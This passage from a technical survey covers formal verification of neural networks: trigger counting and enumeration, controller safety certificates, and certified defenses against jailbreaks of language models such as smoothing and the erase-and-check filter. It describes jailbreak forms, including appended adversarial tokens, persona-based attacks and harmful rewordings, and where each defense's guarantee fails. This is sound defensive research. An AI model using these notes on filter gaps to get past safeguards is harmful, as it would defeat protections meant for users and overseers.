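Björklund and colleagues also report that PREMAP2 is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. But they tested both versions by splitting on neurons, which is not the best way to use PREMAP when the model has few inputs. For one formation-flight region, PREMAP's inner approximation covered none of the set within ten minutes, while PREMAP2's covered 47 percent. Zhang and colleagues, using different hardware, had covered 75 percent of the set for the same region in about three minutes by running PREMAP with splits on the inputs. PREMAP2's advantage is therefore clearest for images.

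PREMAP2 can also weight inputs by their probability, so it can estimate a trigger probability instead of a share of the volume. In one example, a network with five inputs predicts whether a person has a high income. PREMAP2 put the share of women with a positive prediction between 51.1 and 53.2 percent in 36 seconds, while ProbSpec's range after ten minutes was 46.4 to 55.4 percent. ProbSpec's limits didn't vary between runs, but PREMAP2 computes its limits from weighted samples, and they had standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the gap between them.

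### Counting and enumerating the triggers

Marzari and colleagues' exact counting method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any triggers and whether it contains any harmless inputs. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, every part consists entirely of triggers or entirely of harmless inputs, and adding up the sizes of the trigger parts gives the exact share of inputs that trigger the behavior. For networks with two input variables and 64 hidden neurons, this took between three and four hours. With five input variables, it had not finished after 24 hours.

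A simpler method, ProVe, computes only the lowest and highest possible output for each part. If we divide the hand-worked square into 16 equal squares, ProVe proves ten harmless and three harmful, apart from corner points where f is exactly zero. The other three are undecided, so triggers make up between 18.75 and 37.5 percent of the whole square. Splitting the undecided squares again narrows the range. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used ProVe to study thousands of trained agents, including robot controllers. The researchers found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss, and that these regions move unpredictably during training.

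Counting every trigger exactly can take a lot of computation, so Marzari and colleagues developed CountingProVe, which counts exactly in only one small, randomly chosen part of the region. It samples some triggers, cuts the region at their median, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the exact counter can finish quickly. After s cuts, each trigger has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of being in the remaining part. Multiplying the final count by 2ˢ therefore gives the right total on average, even if the cuts divide the triggers very unevenly.

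A single estimate could still be far too high. The program therefore divides each estimate by 2^β, for a small positive β, and takes the lowest result from t independent runs as a lower limit for the triggers. By Markov's inequality, a reduced estimate exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 2^(−β), so the chance that all t do is at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent. Applying the same procedure to the harmless inputs gives an upper limit for the triggers. Each limit is correct with at least 99.2 percent confidence, so both are correct with at least 98.4 percent confidence.

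For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took four hours to show that between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of the region violates the property. Plain sampling would be far better here. If the true rate is about 3.5 percent, 10,000 random inputs give a 99 percent confidence interval about one percentage point wide, and a network of this size can process them in less than a second. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so the extra time gains little. It might do better when triggers are too rare to find by sampling, but the rates in the main results are too high to test this.

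A count also doesn't show where the triggers are. Enumeration methods return a list of regions that together cover a chosen share of the triggers. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic version. Its program labels random inputs as triggers or harmless, trains many decision trees on the labels, and keeps the box-shaped regions that the trees agree on. With high confidence, these boxes cover the chosen share of the triggers, but they may also include harmless inputs.

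The methods differ in what they prove and what they only estimate:

| Method | Certain | Estimated, or true with a stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | Whether the region contains a trigger | |
| Exact counting | The share of triggers | |
| INVPROP | Every trigger lies in the returned set | How much too large the set is |
| PREMAP, from inside | Every input in the polytopes is a trigger | The share of triggers they cover |
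| CountingProVe | | Lower and upper limits on the share of triggers |
| Decision-tree enumeration | | The share of triggers that the boxes cover |
| Uniform sampling | The triggers it finds | The share of triggers |

For blocking inputs, an over-approximation is safer, because a filter that blocks everything in it provably stops every trigger in the region, along with some harmless inputs. A filter based on an under-approximation would block only real triggers but could miss some.

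### Training on the enumerated regions

Clement and colleagues use enumeration to train a safety certificate for a machine with a fixed controller. The certificate is a second network that marks each state of the machine as safe or unsafe. Every state marked safe must obey the safety rule, and the controller must always lead from one such state to another. If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in a state marked safe stays safe indefinitely. The triggers are states marked safe that break one of the conditions.

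An earlier method searched for these states by following gradients, which tends to find isolated examples. Clement and colleagues instead enumerate regions where violations are likely, sample states from them, check each one, and train the certificate on the real violations. When the program finds no more real violations, an exact verifier checks the whole state space. Because the proof comes from this verifier, a poorly chosen region can waste samples but can't lead to a false certificate.

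The table shows the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate covered and the total time, averaged over three runs.

| Task | State variables | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
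| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task, although the times for gradient search varied so much between runs that the exact ratios mean little. Enumeration didn't improve coverage for the cart and pole, where the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly. The regions themselves also helped training. When Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform random samples, training still succeeded on the pendulum, but on the robot arm it produced no verified certificate in 5,000 rounds. With enumeration, training on the arm took about 2,100 rounds.

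They then used the race car's certificate as a filter to override steering commands that would take the car out of the certified states. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. Five runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45 percent. The proof doesn't rule out a rate that high, because it applies to a learned model of the car's motion and assumes that the model is exact.

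### Limits of size, dimension and definition

Verifiers can answer yes-or-no queries for much larger networks than these. In 2023, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) included an object detector with about 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs as an unscored benchmark. Kotha and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 queries in under four seconds each. It proved another 48 within the five-minute limit, and six more when it also used the output property, as INVPROP does. The remaining 62 stayed unresolved. To prove that a region contains no triggers, a verifier only has to show that one bound stays on the right side of zero throughout the region, whereas describing a region that contains both triggers and harmless inputs requires describing the whole boundary between them.

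Following that boundary gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Cutting two inputs into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 boxes, and cutting eight inputs the same way gives 10¹⁶. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth, but the number of parts can double with every neuron that switches within the region.

Volume also becomes a poor measure of safety in high dimensions. With 784 input dimensions, shortening each side of a box by 1 percent leaves 0.04 percent of its volume. An approximation could therefore cover 75 percent of the original box and still miss every image in the smaller one.

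The output property must also be expressed as a list of inequalities. Wu and Hilton's target behavior, in which a chosen token has the highest logit, fits this form with 48,261 inequalities. Misclassification of a digit is harder to express because any of the nine other digits could have the higher score. A researcher can run nine queries or, as Zhang and colleagues did, approximate the set of correctly classified images instead. For a crash several steps ahead, the query must include a model of the vehicle's motion and a copy of the controller for every step. For ten steps, Kotha and colleagues' small controller became a network with 21 layers.

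Most harms that concern developers of language models, such as working instructions for a poison, cannot be defined by a list of inequalities on the model's logits. A researcher could attach a judge network and write the property as a limit on its score, but the proof would then show only how the judge scores the output, not whether the output is harmful. Text inputs also make verification harder.

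## How far input-region proofs extend to language models

A verifier for numerical inputs starts from a region such as a square or a box. Text has no obvious equivalent, so anyone proving something about a language model must first define which texts the proof covers.

### What a region of text can be

One way to define an input region is to list the permitted substitutions. If each of ten positions in a prompt has 20 possible words, the region contains 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, prompts. Running a model on all of them at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 320 years, and an eleventh position would multiply the time by 20.

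A region can also contain every prompt an attacker could make by adding text to a given request. With the 48,262-token vocabulary from the first section, there are about 5×10⁹³ ways to add 20 tokens at the end. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) instead limits the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two texts.

The third option is a ball around a word's embedding, the list of numbers that a transformer looks up for each word before any other computation. The ball contains every point within a distance ε of the embedding. This region is continuous, like those in the previous section, so researchers can adapt the same verification methods.

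Almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no text. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (0, 0) and its synonyms "fine" and "nice" at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest disc centered on "good" that includes both synonyms contains infinitely many points, but only three are words. If the model misbehaves at any other point in the disc, no proof over the disc can succeed, even if all three words are safe. A proof that does succeed is stronger than necessary. If ε is so small that the ball contains no other word, the proof covers only the original text.

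*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a tighter region, the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings. In the example, this is the triangle with the three words at its corners, which has an area of 0.5. For ten positions with 20 options each, 200 embeddings are enough to describe a region that contains all 10¹³ prompts, though the region still includes points between words.

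### Bound propagation through attention

Bound propagation carries the straight-line bounds from the previous section through a network layer by layer. Transformers make this harder because their attention layers multiply together quantities that vary with the input. At each position, an attention head computes a query from the current word and a key from each word it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The head outputs a weighted average of another set of vectors, called values.

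Suppose a number q from the query and a number k from the key both lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds on their product are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ −q + k + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The left-hand bound gives 3 and the right-hand bound gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is the same but the two bounds swap values. A 2020 method by Shi and colleagues always uses the left-hand bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two bounds and adjusts the mixture for each product. It writes the smaller of the two bounds with a ReLU, whose slope α verifiers can already tune.

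They tested this on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. The program searched for the largest ball within which it could prove that moving one word's embedding would not change the classification. On six-layer models, the ball's radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with the older method. For film reviews, the search averaged 973 seconds, compared with 11 for the older method. A simpler version that chooses one of the two bounds by a fixed rule took 13 seconds and improved the radius by up to 1.8 times.

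These models are much simpler than chat models. They have at most six layers and output a single label, and only one word of the input varies. In most transformers, layer normalization rescales each vector by how widely its numbers vary, but the specially trained models use a simplified form. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows why this simplification matters. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, when a vector varies within a ball, bounding its numbers one at a time can overestimate the quadratic part of the change in their variance by a factor of 767.

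Ataei also proves that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Finding the worst output of a single attention head is NP-hard when the query and one key can each vary within a box, even with only two words. If the score between the two words can vary by a moderate amount, no fast method can always estimate the worst output to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P equals NP.

Ataei's own method bounds all the words a head reads together. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than standard bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a varying query, one head took a median of 22 seconds at position 4 and 382 seconds at position 12. At that speed, bounding all 144 heads at position 12 would take about 15 hours and would still produce a separate bound for each head.

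### Exact answers for listed words

A list of substitutions is easier to handle than a box. Let sⱼ be the score of word j and vⱼ its value in the direction being measured. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) > 0.

Once the query word is fixed, each term depends on only one other word. The program can therefore pick the worst candidate for each position separately and repeat this for every possible query word. With 20 options at each of ten positions, this means computing about 3,600 scores instead of doing 10¹³ runs. Ataei proves that the answer is exact.

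But the shortcut works directly only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position depends on the combination of words before it, so each position no longer has a short list of candidates.

### Certificates from majority votes

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote, without using the model's internals. Ye, Gong and Liu applied it to word substitutions in text classifiers in 2020. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it with large language models as the classifiers.

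The argument needs only counting. Suppose a sentence has n words and each copy keeps s of them at random and hides the rest. If an attacker has changed d words, the chance that at least one changed word remains visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If all the changed words are hidden, the original and the attacked sentence produce the same copy. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the vote by at most Δ. With two labels, the winner is safe if its original share is above 0.5 + Δ.

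Suppose a label wins 90 percent of the vote on a 20-word sentence when only two words remain visible. Changing four words gives Δ = 0.37, so the label can't change, whatever the new words are. Changing five gives Δ = 0.45, which is too large to guarantee the label. If ten words stay visible, changing just one gives Δ = 0.5, and no certificate is possible. The model must therefore classify sentences correctly with most of their words missing.

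Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, which makes the vote more decisive. They report larger certified regions with less computation than earlier methods. They also multiply Δ by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how reliably the filled-in words preserve meaning, so setting γ too low would make the certified region too large. The certificate is also limited because it counts changes to a shortened text, in which a language model has kept only the most important words of each sentence. An attacker who changes the original could also change which words the model keeps.

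Smoothing has other variants for text. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at an adaptable rate. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of a chat prompt but leaves the system's fixed instructions intact.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense, applies voting to jailbreaks. It changes random characters in N copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the chance that the defense holds as

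Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With ten copies, the defense holds 99.4 percent of the time if α is 0.8, but only 37 percent of the time if α is 0.4.

To calculate α, the certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It assumes only that an attack with that many changes fails with at least a stated probability, which researchers estimate from known attacks. Neither certificate covers an attack that survives these changes more often than assumed. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which extends the theory of such defenses and also works with closed models, may have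 the same limit.

### Filters that check shortened prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens prompts before they reach the chat model. The filter, called erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety classifier on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any version.

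Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Once the filter deletes those 15 tokens, only the original request remains. If the classifier recognizes that request as harmful, the filter blocks the attack, whatever the 15 tokens were. Checking 21 versions of the prompt therefore covers all 5×10⁹³ possible 20-token endings.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the filter must check:

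| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7×10²⁰ |

The certified rate is the classifier's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. It was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100 percent with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained on requests from the same collection. Allowing for more added tokens doesn't change the rate, but it takes more computation and raises the risk of blocking harmless prompts. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, the filter would block 2 percent of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 84 percent with 1,800. In practice the errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from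 the end, the filter passed 97 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT.

Of these results, only this one covers attacks of realistic length on chat models, but its guarantee applies to the filter's verdict, not the chat model's answer. It also requires the prompt to contain a recognizable harmful request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that persona-based jailbreaks don't fit this description, because the attack isn't contained in a short piece of added text.

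### A region, a distribution and a single prompt

Researchers use words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" for three different claims:

- A region proof establishes that no input in a stated region triggers the behavior.
- A statement about a distribution limits, with a stated confidence, the share of randomly drawn inputs that trigger it.
- An output bound limits the probability that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer.

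If exactly one of the 10¹³ prompts in the substitution example is a trigger under greedy decoding, a region proof is impossible. Testing 10,000 random prompts without a failure would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that there are at most about three billion triggers. A bound on the answers to any other prompt would give no information about the one that fails.

A smoothing certificate covers every sentence in the region, including the worst one, if the estimated vote on the original sentence is right. Its confidence level reflects the uncertainty in that estimate, and doesn't make the certificate a statement about a distribution.

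Wadhwa and colleagues draw random adversarial system prompts and wrap them around requests. They then use BEAVER, their search through the tree of possible answers, to bound how often the model breaks a given rule under each system prompt. For every model and task they tested, at least 42 percent of the prompts in this distribution make the model break the rule more than a tenth of the time, with 95 percent confidence. This shows that failures are common, but it can't prove that any region is free of them.

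A safety guarantee for a chat model would have to show that p(x) is below some limit for every prompt x in a region. BEAVER needed two minutes per prompt on its harder tasks. At that rate, bounding p(x) for 10¹³ prompts would take about 39 million years, and many of the bounds would still be too loose to certify safety.

### Obstacles to a proof for a chat model

Scale is the most obvious obstacle. Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, and their main experiments use GPT-2. Each layer's bounds include some combinations of values that can't occur, and the next layer's bounds must account for all of them. By the final layer, the bounds may include almost any output.

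Long answers also make proofs harder. A classifier runs once, but a chat model runs again for every token, and each token it chooses becomes part of the next input. Even with greedy decoding, a proof about a 100-token answer would have to follow 100 linked runs of the model. With sampling, Nazeri and colleagues point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, whatever the size of the model. For 100 tokens and the vocabulary above, there are about 10⁴⁶⁸ possible answers. Under ordinary sampling, every answer has a positive probability, so the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer is false.

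A researcher could prove a simpler property of the kind existing methods are designed for, such as that a refusal's first token keeps the highest logit throughout a region. But a model can begin with a refusal and still give the harmful information.

The judge is a further problem because a proof would concern its verdicts rather than actual harm. A region proof by bound propagation would also have to carry its bounds through the judge, whereas BEAVER can treat a neural judge as a black box because it checks one answer at a time. The region proof would fail if the judge wrongly flagged a single answer, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴ would flag about a billion of the 10¹³ prompts even if every answer were harmless.

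The claim is also false for many regions. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, most of the harmful requests had a rewording that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The developer would have to change the model before any verifier, however fast, could prove that regions containing those rewordings are safe.

### Shorter proofs from known mechanisms

A proof can be much shorter if researchers know how a model computes its answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all.

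The researchers examined the weights and found that each model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. This lets a proof skip most inputs. A model is guaranteed to answer correctly on a sequence if it does so on a related set of simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof replaces the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern and assumes the worst case for the rest.

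| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the dominant attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |

If we treat a wrong answer as the target behavior, these are proved upper limits on the number of triggering inputs in the whole input space. On average, about 13,000 inputs are triggers. The proof with 2²⁵ operations is four million times shorter than checking every input, but it guarantees only that there are at most about 790,000 triggers.

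The main obstacle was that several parts of the model each had a small unexplained error, and the proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this assumption made the proved error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the accuracy bound was useless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with heuristic estimates of the typical case, such as those based on the presumption of independence, but the result would no longer be a proof.

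*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025. It recommends using such proofs to test explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behavior) that provably work throughout a continuous region. According to Ladner and Althoff, this work covers vision models. For language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in the largest systems.

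Ladner and Althoff have taken a step toward proofs for language models by verifying the tools that researchers use to interpret them. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of features with readable labels. Explanations based on these features are unreliable if the reconstruction fails on some inputs, so they prove a limit on the reconstruction error for every point in a region of activations. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind lowered this limit by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21 percent of sentences when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

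These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff propose joining them by verifying each block separately, then checking that all of its possible outputs fall inside the region already verified for the next block. If they don't, a developer can compute tighter bounds, verify a larger region or retrain the block. The regions verified so far are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.
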